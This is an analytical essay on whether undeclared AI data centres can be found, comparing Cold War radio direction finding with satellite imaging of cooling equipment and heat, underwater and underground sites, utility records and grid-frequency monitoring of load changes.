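The US Navy built 14 circular antenna arrays for direction finding between 1962 and 1964, according to the Historic American Buildings Survey. David Mowry of the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, counts 13 by 1966 in a declassified history. The array in Hawaii had an outer ring, 873 feet (266 metres) across, of 120 aerials for the higher frequencies and an inner ring of 40 for the lower ones. A screen of wires behind each ring blocked signals from the far side.

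A rotating switch combined the signals from a group of neighbouring aerials so that a wave from straight ahead added up in step while waves from other directions partly cancelled. As the switch moved around the ring of aerials, the beam swept the whole horizon. The sweep has to complete a turn well within the length of a burst, or it may miss the burst.

A wider aerial gives more accurate bearings because it forms a narrower beam. The beam's width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the aerial's width. At 10 megahertz the wavelength is 30 metres, so an aerial 266 metres wide can form a beam of about 6 or 7 degrees, and an operator can judge the beam's centre much more precisely than that. The navy expected a typical error of about 1 degree, compared with 3 degrees for the eight-aerial rings. At 3,000 kilometres, this reduces the sideways error from about 157 kilometres to 52.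 A computer then combined the bearings in less than a second, giving more weight to stations with a better record.

Grobmeier says in *End of an Era* that most of the arrays lasted into the late 1990s. The navy has since dismantled or abandoned nearly all of them, probably because so much military traffic had moved from shortwave to satellites. Lux Ex Umbra's *The FRD-10* (2005) cites a leaked document showing that the NSA still ran a worldwide shortwave direction-finding service called CROSSHAIR.

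### What brevity protects against

Kurier and the Soviet bursts were about equally short, so the different outcomes must come mainly from the receivers. A receiver that takes 60 seconds to scan a band has about a one-in-three chance of catching a single 20-second signal, but less than a one-in-a-hundred chance of catching a half-second signal.

Locating the source is harder still, because at least two stations must catch the same burst. If both scan independently, the chance that both catch a given half-second burst is about 1 in 14,400. After 100 bursts at unpredictable times, one scanning station has a 57 per cent chance of catching at least one, but two stations have less than a 1 per cent chance of ever catching the same one.

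Continuous recording changes both figures. A station that records the whole band captures every burst on its drum, however short, as long as the signal is strong enough. Once any station notices a burst, all the others can look it up in their recordings. Brevity therefore defeats a sensor that someone has to tune or point in time, but not a network that continuously records all directions and frequencies.

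### Sending less energy to the listener

A sender can still escape such a network if the signal reaching it is too weak to stand out from the background. In open space, the power that a receiver collects is

S = P × G × A ÷ (4πR²),

where *P* is the transmitter's power, *G* is how strongly its aerial favours the receiver's direction, *A* is the receiver's collecting area and *R* is the distance. Reflection from the ionosphere complicates this for shortwave, but the reasoning is the same. If the signal lasts for a time *T* and the noise has a power *N* per hertz of bandwidth, the figure that matters is

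signal-to-noise ratio = S × T ÷ N.

Cutting a message from 20 seconds to 0.45 at the same power lowers this ratio by a factor of 44, so brevity gives some protection even against a recorder. But it also weakens the signal for the sender's own side by the same factor. At equal power, a Kurier pulse carried a fiftieth of the energy of a hand-sent dot, and the German shore station still had to read it. An enemy with better aerials could probably detect whatever that station could read. The Wullenweber was an advance in this respect, since the Naval Research Laboratory's *NRL Memorandum Report 701* reports that it gave higher signal-to-noise ratios as well as better bearings.

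To hide from such an enemy, the sender must weaken the signal more for the enemy than for his own side. One way is to use a directional link, which lowers *G* towards everyone except the intended receiver. If an eavesdropper off to the side gets a thousandth of the power, he has to come about 32 times closer to hear the signal equally well. A narrow beam requires an aerial several wavelengths across. At 10 megahertz that means 100 metres or more, which is far too large for a submarine, but at microwave frequencies a small dish is enough.

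The other method is spread spectrum, in which the sender uses a secret code to distribute the signal over a wide band. A signal ten times as strong as the noise in a 1-kilohertz band has a hundredth of the noise's power when spread over 1 megahertz. The intended receiver uses the code to reverse the spreading and recover the original ratio of ten. An eavesdropper without the code sees a band that is 1 per cent noisier than usual.

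A listener may still detect a very faint transmission by measuring the total power in the band for long enough. Random variation in that measurement shrinks with the square root of bandwidth multiplied by time. Over one second the variation is about 0.1 per cent, so a transmission that adds 1 per cent to the power is easy to see. Over a millisecond it is about 3 per cent, which hides the transmission. A transmission that is both very faint and short can therefore evade even a continuous recorder.

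Longer averaging also helps only if the eavesdropper knows what the band normally contains. If other transmitters make the background vary unpredictably by 5 per cent, he will not detect a steady excess of 1 per cent however long he measures. Searching for a data centre's heat presents a similar problem, because the temperature of its surroundings changes with the weather, the season and the time of day.

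## Can a hidden data centre be found from its heat and cooling equipment?

Analysts can probably recognise a data centre of more than about 10 megawatts by its cooling equipment if nobody has disguised it and they know roughly where to look. Below that size, the equipment looks more and more like an ordinary building's. Heat is a weaker clue than the cooling equipment, but it can show whether a known site is running.

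A site of 10,000 H100s draws 13 megawatts and has to release nearly all of it as heat for as long as it runs, because computing does no mechanical work and stores almost no energy.

A single satellite can locate a heat source, whereas an HF/DF station needed a second bearing to get a fix. The satellite's line of sight ends at the ground, so each pixel of its image corresponds to one place. *About HotSat-1*, the European Space Agency's description of a British thermal-imaging satellite, gives a position error within 30 metres for 90% of points, from an altitude of 500 kilometres. That is an angle of about 0.003 degrees, compared with roughly 1 degree for the best Cold War direction finders. Telling a data centre from the other buildings in the image is harder than locating it.

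### Seeing heat and seeing equipment

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that warm surfaces emit, so it works at night and can show whether a machine is running. An optical camera records reflected sunlight and shows the machine whether or not it is running.

Most of a data centre's heat leaves as warm air or water vapour, which a thermal camera barely detects. The camera instead records surfaces that the heat has warmed, such as coils, pipes and casings. Because a cooling tower works by evaporating water, it may be little warmer than the air around it.

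A satellite's ability to detect warm equipment depends heavily on its pixel size. Suppose a 13-megawatt site has 500 square metres of equipment that is 10 degrees warmer than its surroundings. A satellite with 100-metre pixels would average that warmth over 10,000 square metres and record a rise of half a degree. Sunlight could easily warm a dark roof by more than that. With 3.5-metre pixels, the equipment would fill about 40 pixels at close to the full 10 degrees.

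The optical signature is especially useful in a search because a data centre's chillers stay on the roof even when it is idle. A direction finder had nothing to measure once a U-boat stopped transmitting. An owner who runs the chips only in bursts also still needs enough cooling for when they all run at once.

### Estimating power by counting fans

Epoch AI, a non-profit institute, maintains a public database of large AI data centres. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish such a site from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units with fans on top stand around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a row beside it. A substation connects it to the grid, although in China the substation is often in its own building.

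Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at the institute, told the reporter of 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the team concentrates on cooling because it often has little other information about a site's power. The analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and measure the fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, converts these measurements into cooling capacity. Then

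IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total site power = IT power × peak PUE.

IT power is the power the computing equipment draws. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole site's maximum power to the computing equipment's. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for most others.

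A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts from these figures. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to a cooling capacity of about 212 megawatts.

The method is usually less precise than that. Based on product specifications, the true capacity could be half or double the estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where the analysts had another estimate, such as one based on the number of chips, the model's estimate was between 77 and 118 per cent of it. However, they had tuned the model partly on those comparisons, so the agreement is not an independent test. They expect four in five estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true capacity.

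Misidentifying the equipment causes much larger errors. The analysts first estimated a Microsoft building in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for its size, because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious fans outside, so a large site can lack the most useful of the three features. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips pack more power into the same space.

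Cooling capacity also indicates only the most power a site could draw. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60 to 80 per cent of capacity. Estimating computing capacity from power adds more uncertainty, because chips differ in efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, a site in Memphis, Tennessee, has the equivalent of 1.11 million H100s on 946 megawatts. Its *Huawei Horinger* puts a site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts. By these estimates, the Memphis site gets about two and a half times as much computing from each watt. Analysts can infer a known company's chip type from sales data, but they could not do that for an unknown owner.

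### Recognising a site is easier than finding one

Epoch AI usually learns of a data centre from a company announcement, a news report, another database or a social media post, then uses satellite images to help pin down the location. For example, its analysts first learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from The New York Times. They then read that some were in Madison County, which narrowed their search of satellite images to a single county. There they spotted a large stretch of freshly cleared land and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

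The database covered 13 American sites when it launched in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put their share at about 15 per cent of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten applied the same percentage to a later total of 20.2 million chips. Coverage had reached 44 per cent across 86 sites by mid-September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and 46 per cent by 3 December, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

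These percentages do not measure the chance of finding a hidden site. The low 2025 figure partly reflected a decision to start with the largest American sites, and the higher figure reflects a wider search for sites that were mostly not hidden. Epoch AI warns that some data centres will be too obscure to appear in any report or database, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could together provide significant computing power.

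The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is more sceptical about searching. Its author, a trained imagery analyst who contributed to Epoch AI's work, considers optical images good for following construction but poorly suited to identifying data centres from scratch. Even very large ones may have buildings too generic to recognise.

Her first case, a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, illustrates both points. An image from May 2024, before the developer, Khazna, announced the project, showed two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units, but nothing that would have indicated a data centre. By 14 October, the day before the announcement, a free image with 10-metre pixels showed the outline of the site and the beginnings of a road.

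Once the location was known, the images could be used to check the company's claims. On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but a photograph taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel still seemed to be nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its schedule also slipped. It first promised operation by the third quarter of 2025 and later gave December 2026 for the initial phase.

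Analysts could recover this history because satellites had photographed the area before anyone had a reason to look. The US Navy's Boresight stations similarly recorded the radio spectrum and searched the recordings afterwards for Soviet bursts. After a tip about a finished building, an analyst can look at earlier pictures of its foundations, which may show how many rows of equipment it will hold.

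The second case is the original Colossus site in Memphis, which the company xAI built to hold 200,000 chips. The report identifies cooling towers, air-cooled chillers, gas turbines and three substations. The local utility had published capacities for two of the substations, and the third looked about as large as the 150-megawatt one, which the utility's later figures confirmed. Epoch AI's cooling estimates for the site ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300. At the end of March 2025 an aircraft photographed 35 gas turbines there, although FAS reports that the permits on offer covered only 15. Residents complained, and xAI began to remove the extra turbines. Overhead images did expose an undeclared installation here, but the site's location was already known.

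Searching without a tip costs far more. Commercial high-resolution images start at about $15 per square kilometre, so imaging a country the size of China once would cost more than $140 million. A government with its own satellites could avoid that price and skip deserts and mountains, but it would still have to examine the images and repeat the search as new buildings appeared.

### How the signature fades with size

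Automatic image recognition would make such a search more practical. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Those four drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts, and one of the smallest was a university cluster.

Four failures are too few to establish a limit. A classifier that recognised half of all small sites would still miss all four about one time in 16. The perfect score on larger sites is also weak evidence that the classifier would recognise disguised ones. Whether the tool could be used to search a country depends on its false-alarm rate, which Koopmanschap and Barten do not give. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of a million industrial buildings, inspectors would have to rule out 10,000 sites. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt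 figure rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

They also offer a physical reason for the limit, which is that smaller sites need less unusual equipment.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Cooling equipment they expect | How common it is on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Towers on 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², and on 3% of the rest |
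| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers on 3% of buildings, with 19% of all floor space |
| 100 | Small outdoor condensers beside a 12-metre container | Packaged air conditioning on 43% of buildings, with 58% of all floor space |

A 10,000-chip site stands out because it has a row of cooling towers but could fit into about 2,000 square metres, and buildings that small hardly ever have them. The chillers at a 1,000-chip site look like those of a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A 100-chip site has nothing distinctive for an analyst to look for.

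The type of equipment is a less reliable guide than the table suggests. The OpenAI site at Abilene, Texas, one of the largest in the world, uses air-cooled chillers, so a 10,000-chip site could use them too. But a chiller rated at 300 tons of refrigeration removes only about 1 megawatt of heat, so removing 13 megawatts would take at least a dozen, far more than a supermarket has. The signature probably fades gradually as the number of chillers falls, with no sharp change at 10 megawatts.

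Aircraft and drones can photograph equipment from the side and resolve details of a few centimetres. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone footage, including thermal footage, to work out when a site starts operating. But better pictures do not help when the equipment is ordinary, and a state hiding a data centre can close its airspace.

Deliberate concealment weakens all these estimates. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000. They base an upper bound on sales records. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. This bound excludes little, since a million H100-equivalents would nearly match Colossus 2.

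### What thermal satellites add

Commercial thermal images became much sharper in 2023, when the British company SatVu launched HotSat-1. Its pixels were 3.5 metres across directly below the satellite and 6.8 metres at a steep angle, and it could distinguish temperatures about 2 degrees apart. It could return to the same place every one or two days, but it failed after six months. SatVu launched HotSat-2, also with 3.5-metre resolution, in March 2026, and it entered service in June (SatNews, *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite*, 2026). In December the company released the first pictures from a third satellite (SatNews, *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises*, 2026).

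These satellites are better suited to monitoring known sites than to searching large areas for new ones. HotSat-1 could take 200 scenes a day, each covering about 16 square kilometres, so it could check 200 suspect sites daily. At that rate, it would take about eight years to photograph a country the size of China once. The nine satellites that SatVu plans would need eleven months. If searchers could narrow the area to 100,000 square kilometres of industrial land, one satellite could cover it in a month.

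Cloud would lengthen all these times, because it blocks infrared at these wavelengths. A satellite that passes every day may therefore not get a usable image every day. Customers placing standard orders with the image reseller UP42 cannot set a cloud-cover limit below 25 per cent, and those who pay for high priority cannot set a limit at all.

SatVu promotes its satellites as a way to see whether a site is working. SatVu (2025) published an image of a bitcoin-mining data centre at Rockdale, Texas, in which chillers, transformers and electrical yards stand out from cooler parts of the site. The company said this showed "near-real-time activity inside" the data centre, but the camera recorded only the outside. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* also notes that the image came from HotSat-1, so it was about two years old. SatVu published no power readings to check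 its interpretation against. It also has a commercial interest in the claim, because it hopes to sell such images to hedge funds and traders who want to know when a data centre starts up.

The image makes it plausible that analysts could tell an active section from a dormant one. It would be harder to tell what the site is used for, since the hot equipment in the image belongs to a bitcoin mine and an AI site's chillers would look much the same.

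Better evidence that thermal images reveal activity comes from oil refining. HotSat-2 photographed a refinery at Santiago de Cuba on 25 April 2026, and SatVu points out that the Cuban government announced the refinery's restart two days later. The announcement gives some independent support for reading the image as a sign of activity. But a refinery's furnaces are far hotter than a chiller, and SatVu already knew where the refinery was.

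### How quickly the equipment warms and cools

SatVu's images are snapshots and do not show how fast heat follows a change in load, but a simple calculation gives the scale. Suppose equipment of mass *M* and specific heat *c* settles at a temperature Δ*T* above its surroundings while it carries away heat at a rate *P*. Its time constant is then roughly

τ = M × c × ΔT ÷ P.

When the chips stop, the extra warmth falls to 37 per cent of its starting level after one time constant and to 5 per cent after three. It builds up again with the same time constant when they restart.

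A 13-megawatt site might circulate 100 tonnes of water at 10 degrees above the outside air. Water has a specific heat of 4,200 joules per kilogram per degree, so the time constant τ is about 320 seconds. If the pumps and fans keep running after the computers shut down, the cooling equipment loses nearly all its extra warmth within about a quarter of an hour. If the operator turns off the pumps and fans too, the warmth lasts longer.

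Large transformers warm and cool more slowly because they contain tonnes of oil. Their time constants are typically two to three hours, so an hour after a shutdown a transformer would still have about two-thirds of its extra warmth. A thick concrete roof can take half a day to respond, but the sun usually affects its temperature more than the computers do.

A training run's power rises and falls about once a second as the chips alternate between computing and exchanging results. The cooling water, with a time constant of 320 seconds, would reduce those swings by a factor of about 2,000, so a thermal image cannot reveal them. After an hour's pause in training, the chillers would be cool but the transformers would still be warm. Unlike a radio signal, heat remains after the computing stops, but only for minutes or hours, so a satellite that passes once a day could easily miss it.

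### Sites under water and underground

Water can hide both the equipment and the heat. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents that would draw 150 to 200 megawatts, housed in sealed capsules on the seabed about 35 metres down. Existing underwater sites are much smaller. Microsoft's best-known underwater experiment, off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, drew 240 kilowatts.

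The sea would carry the heat away faster than it could build up. For water moving at speed *v* past a cluster of width *w*, and mixing to a depth *d*, the temperature rise is

ΔT = P ÷ (C × v × w × d),

where *C* is the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of water by one degree, about 4 million joules. Teague and colleagues chose figures that favour detection: 200 megawatts from a cluster only 100 metres wide, with all the heat in a layer 10 metres deep. Even then, a current of 0.17 metres per second would keep the rise to 0.3 degrees, which is within the sea's natural variation. Coastal currents are usually faster. In nearly still water, 150 megawatts could warm the surface by 0.7 to 2.4 degrees, so a lake or sheltered inlet would be a poor hiding place.

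Satellites have tracked warm water from a Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometres, but that plant generates about 5,900 megawatts and releases its heat at the surface from one point. HotSat-2's sharper images would not help much, because measuring sea temperature accurately requires two longer infrared wavelengths to correct for moisture in the air, and the satellites that record both have much larger pixels. Averaging many images might reveal a small, permanent warm patch, but only if analysts knew what the temperature there would be without the data centre.

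Sound gives searchers a somewhat better chance. Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the power supply, and two floating listening devices could locate the source by taking bearings on the hum, much as HF/DF stations did with radio signals. Teague and colleagues estimate a range of 5 to 20 kilometres, so the devices would usually have to be inside the other state's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same hum, so searchers would probably need a sonar survey of the seabed to confirm its source.

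Building such a site would be far more conspicuous than running it. The capsules are pressure vessels, which require skills similar to those for building full-sized submarines, and only 14 to 17 countries can build those. About 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can handle the heavy power cables a large cluster would need. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot one that has switched off its transmitter, even at night or through cloud. This surveillance would miss a cable that a state had laid before the agreement began, or one that passed for an ordinary commercial project.

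Repairs could expose the site later, because vessels might have to keep returning to the same spot. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Many faults need no visit, and a state could avoid repeated visits for the rest by installing spare equipment and routing work around failures, but this would take a lot of money and time.

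Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more probably hide its chips underground or in an ordinary industrial building, where technicians can reach them. Underground, the surrounding rock would absorb little of the chips' heat. Heat spreads only about five metres into solid rock in the nine and a half months that 10,000 H100s need for 10^26 operations. If a cavern had 10,000 square metres of wall and those five metres of rock warmed by 20 degrees, the rock would absorb less than 1 per cent of the chips' heat. Air or water would have to carry the rest to the surface, where a vent or outfall might reveal the site.

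Excavation can also pass for mining or civil engineering, and a converted factory needs even less explanation because deliveries and staff there attract no attention. Teague and colleagues think excavated sites and converted factories might be easier to detect than an underwater site once they are running, but much easier to build unnoticed. A factory may already have cooling towers, in which case the mismatch that reveals a 10,000-chip site disappears. Its electricity use would still rise, and the utility's records would show the increase unless the factory generates its own power.

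## Can the electricity grid reveal and locate an undeclared load?

A utility that searches its own records can probably find an undeclared site of 10 megawatts or more, because the records tie every large load to an address. Outsiders can measure a grid's frequency from an ordinary wall socket, but the published methods for locating a disturbance this way need a sudden change of hundreds of megawatts. Even then, half of the location estimates are off by more than 135 kilometres.

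### Screening a utility's records

Most buildings use more electricity by day than by night, but a data centre can use a similar amount around the clock. The simplest search is therefore to check meter readings for large loads that hardly vary. Koopmanschap and Barten list other customers this would also find, including cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, and large hospitals and university campuses.

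The number of candidates depends on the size of load investigators search for. Pilz and Heim estimate, with only 70 per cent confidence, that there are 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. They think this range is probably too low because it misses some sites that companies run for themselves and some in China. Cryptocurrency mines add to the total. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts, or an average of 75 megawatts each. Investigators could check a few thousand large loads one by one, but not the 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts or the millions of ordinary businesses with similar loads.

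Comparing power with floor area would shorten the list. A site of 10,000 H100s in a 2,000-square-metre building would use 6,500 watts per square metre, while the average American commercial building uses roughly 15. Hospitals and cold stores also use far less than the data centre, but cryptocurrency mines do not. This comparison would also not single out a data centre in one corner of a large factory.

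Total consumption is a useful clue even when the load is irregular. Performing 10^26 operations on 10,000 H100s takes about 90 gigawatt-hours, and the owner would use at least that much even if the chips ran only half the time. A search for customers using more electricity than their declared business would need would find this one, although a search for flat loads might miss it.

### Illegal mining as a field test

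Illegal cryptocurrency mines are the closest thing to a real test of these methods. Their owners fill ordinary buildings with computers, run them day and night and try to keep the utility from noticing. Many also steal the electricity, so it never appears on a customer's bill.

A utility can find stolen power by measuring what leaves a substation on each local line and subtracting the total on the customers' meters. Part of the difference is always energy lost as heat in the wires, so a small theft is easy to overlook. If a line carries 10 megawatts and normally loses 5 per cent, a theft of 130 kilowatts raises the apparent loss to 6.3 per cent. A theft of 13 megawatts would overload the line. In 2018 the grid company in Tianjin, China, reported a suspicious line after losses rose, and police seized 600 cryptocurrency-mining computers, which together would have drawn a little under a megawatt.

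Malaysia has found far more mines. Its energy ministry told parliament in November 2025 that the main utility, Tenaga Nasional, had identified 13,827 premises stealing power for mining since 2020, at a cost of about 4.6 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion). At half a ringgit per kilowatt-hour, that is about 9 billion kilowatt-hours, or an average of 185 megawatts over the whole period. That is as much power as 140,000 H100s use, but the average site was tiny. Inspectors used substation meters, records of suspect tenants, and drones with thermal cameras. Their work shows that a determined utility can find small sites, though it took years and how many sites they missed is unknown.

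A case in Iran is closer in size to an AI training site. In June 2021 police found 7,000 mining machines in an abandoned factory in Tehran, the largest seizure there until then. At 1.5 to 3 kilowatts each, the machines would have drawn 10 to 20 megawatts, about as much as 10,000 H100s. A month earlier President Hassan Rouhani had estimated that unlicensed mining drew about 2,000 megawatts and licensed mining 300. If he was right, the seizure removed about 1 per cent of the unlicensed load.

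China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which estimates miners' locations from their internet addresses, recorded none in China that July and August. In September, China's share of the world total was back above 20 per cent, probably 2 or 3 gigawatts. The centre concluded that miners were operating covertly, often at small, scattered sites or on power from outside the public grid. The estimate is rough because internet addresses are easy to disguise. Still, gigawatts of computing apparently continued even though the government controlled the utilities and had ordered the mines to close.

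Miners can scatter their machines across many sites more easily than AI developers can, because mining machines hardly need to communicate, whereas the chips in an ordinary training run exchange data constantly. But miners have to hide from the utility, while a government that runs a secret AI site can tell the utility to keep quiet.

### Locating a disturbance from its arrival times

A foreign investigator who cannot see the meters can still measure the grid's frequency. All the generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step, at 60 cycles per second in North America and 50 in most other countries. They speed up slightly when a large load suddenly switches off, because they have less to push against, and slow down when one switches on.

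The generators nearest the change respond first, then pull on their neighbours through the transmission lines. *Electromechanical Wave Green's Function Estimation from Ambient Electrical Grid Frequency Noise* (Backhaus and Liu, 2011) describes waves that spread in rough circles from a major disturbance. These waves typically travel at several hundred kilometres per second, hundreds of times slower than radio.

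The University of Tennessee and Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) record them with a network called FNET/GridEye. It has more than 300 recorders in the United States, according to ORNL's *Grid-wide performance monitoring*, and they plug into ordinary 120-volt outlets. Each recorder measures the frequency ten times a second and stamps the reading with GPS time. An outlet is good enough because a change in frequency passes through transformers unaltered. In the late 2000s a recorder cost about $1,000 to install, compared with up to $100,000 for a phasor measurement unit, the instrument that utilities use in high-voltage substations. At that time only about half the recorders were working at any given moment, since each depended on its host for power, an internet connection and a view of the sky.

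*Frequency Observations and Statistic Analysis of Worldwide Main Power Grids Using FNET/GridEye* (2019) describes measurements of other countries' main grids made with the same recorders. A government could presumably place one in any building it occupies abroad, including an embassy, but it would need several, well spread out, to locate a load.

Locating the source works like the arrival-time method that engineers tested against Kurier. Suppose a disturbance starts at an unknown point (*x*, *y*) at an unknown time *t*, and the wave travels at speed *v*. If it reaches a recorder at (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ) at time *t*ₙ, then

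(xₙ − x)² + (yₙ − y)² = v² × (tₙ − t)².

The calculation has three unknowns, so it needs at least three recorders, and in practice it uses up to ten. Subtracting one recorder's equation from another's removes the squared unknowns and leaves linear equations, which a computer solves for the best fit.

The wave's arrival time is hard to pinpoint because the grid's frequency is always fluctuating slightly. At 500 kilometres per second, an error of a tenth of a second shifts the estimated distance by 50 kilometres. Assuming a single wave speed also causes errors. *A Simulation-based Education Approach for the Electromagnetic and Electromechanical Transient Waves* (2020) attributes the error in its simulated example to waves travelling faster in some directions than in others. Backhaus and Liu used background fluctuations in a small set of FNET data to work out how waves travel, without waiting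 for a major disturbance. Applied to a whole grid, their method could help correct for such differences by giving investigators a map of wave behaviour in advance.

In a test on 100 confirmed events on American grids, an improved version of FNET/GridEye's location method had a median error of 84 miles (135 kilometres), about as precise as a wartime shore fix on a U-boat. The average error was 128 miles and the worst was 732. When a generator failed in Michigan in October 2019, the older method was off by 266 miles and the improved one by 92.

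Some of the best results depend on information that searchers for a hidden site would not have. For a 2018 generator failure in Florida, the improved method was only 45 miles out because it chose the power station nearest the recorder with the strongest oscillation. That works when the source must be on a known list of power stations, but nobody has such a list of undeclared data centres.

A fix with a median error of 135 kilometres still narrows a search. A circle of that radius would contain the site half the time. It covers about 57,000 square kilometres, which the thermal satellite HotSat-1 could have photographed in 18 clear days.

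### Data centres that dropped off the grid

Data centres have already caused disturbances large enough for these networks to detect. On 22 July 2026 a mechanical failure put a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia out of service. The grid's protection cleared the fault correctly, but many data centres switched to their backup generators. *When Gigawatts of Computational Load Disappear* (Chertkov, 2026) reports that load first dropped by 2,970 megawatts, and that the resulting voltage disturbance triggered a second drop of 1,099 megawatts. The grid lost about 3.8 gigawatts of load in all. *Large Load Risk*, by the Texas grid reliability overseer Texas RE, describes a rapid frequency spike across the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that serves most of eastern North America.

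*Data Center Load Reductions* (Alalem Albustami, Taha and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier loss of about 1,500 megawatts after a transmission fault in July 2024. Utility Dive reports two more losses in February 2025, of 1.8 gigawatts and 428 megawatts. An official of PJM, the regional grid operator, counted the 2026 event as the third measurable one in two years (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events*, 2026).

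Such faults might expose a hidden site, because its owner does not choose when they happen. A voltage dip that makes declared data centres switch to backup could do the same to an undeclared one nearby. If the grid operator subtracted the drop in demand at all its known customers from the total drop, some would remain unexplained, but the accounting would have to be very accurate. Chertkov's two waves add up to about 4,070 megawatts, roughly 270 more than the total, a discrepancy about twice the load of a 130-megawatt site.

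More accurate records of what declared sites did during a fault would let a grid operator notice a smaller unexplained remainder. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, has called for disturbance recorders at large computing facilities. It also proposes a new category, the "Computational Load Entity", for some of these customers, according to the American Public Power Association. However, new rules may remove the clue, since PJM wants data centres to stay connected through ordinary faults.

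A drop in load does not prove that the chips stopped working. Alalem Albustami and colleagues show mathematically that, once the first rapid changes have settled, the voltage and current where a site joins the grid can be identical whether a fifth of the equipment switches to batteries or generators and keeps computing, or all of it stays connected but does a fifth less work. The two cases can differ in the first moments, but only a fast, sensitive recorder at the site might capture that. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) makes a similar point about wide-area monitoring, which can detect a loss of load without recording the site's response in enough detail to explain it.

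### How large a step stands out?

The July event also helps to estimate how far a smaller site would move the frequency. Engineers describe a grid's response as the number of megawatts it takes to change the frequency by 0.1 hertz. If that number is β, a sudden change of *P* megawatts shifts the frequency by

Δf = 0.1 × P ÷ β.

NERC's *OY 2025 Frequency Bias Annual Calculations* (2025) gives two figures for the Eastern Interconnection. One is the minimum response that the grid must provide, 922.9 megawatts per 0.1 hertz. The other, 4,714.1, is a setting that operators use to control their generators. Neither is a measurement, but together they give a range for a 130-megawatt site with 100,000 H100s:

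0.1 × 130 ÷ 922.9 ≈ 0.014 hertz

0.1 × 130 ÷ 4,714.1 ≈ 0.003 hertz.

The lower figure looks more realistic. The loss of 3.8 gigawatts in July 2026 pushed the frequency to 60.092 hertz. If the frequency started at exactly 60 hertz, the response was about 4,100 megawatts per 0.1 hertz, so a 130-megawatt step would change the frequency by about 0.003 hertz. A 13-megawatt site would change it by a tenth of that.

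A good recorder can measure 0.003 hertz. The difficulty is that the frequency normally wanders by 0.01 to 0.02 hertz as millions of customers switch things on and off. A sudden step is easier to spot than a slow drift of the same size, so FNET/GridEye's method looks at how fast the frequency changes. The initial rate is

rate = P × f ÷ (2 × E),

where *f* is the grid's normal frequency and *E* is the energy stored in its spinning machines. For the Eastern Interconnection, 2 million megawatt-seconds is a plausible round figure for *E*. A 130-megawatt step would then change the frequency by about 0.002 hertz per second. Published versions of the method use thresholds between 0.005 and 0.022 hertz per second, which correspond to steps of about 330 to 1,500 megawatts. Recorders close to the source see a faster change, so they might detect something smaller.

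*Measurement-Based Assessment of Decadal Inertia and Primary Frequency Response Trends* (Dulal, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) excluded generator failures of 800 megawatts or less from its estimates of β because the results scattered too much. This cutoff applies to measuring the grid's response, not to detecting a disturbance, but it gives an idea of how noisy the data are.

A given change in load shifts the frequency more on a smaller grid. Texas RE gives a minimum response of 412 megawatts per 0.1 hertz for the separate Texas grid, so a 130-megawatt step could shift the frequency there by up to 0.03 hertz. A hidden site would be easier to detect in a small country with few connections to its neighbours than in the eastern United States.

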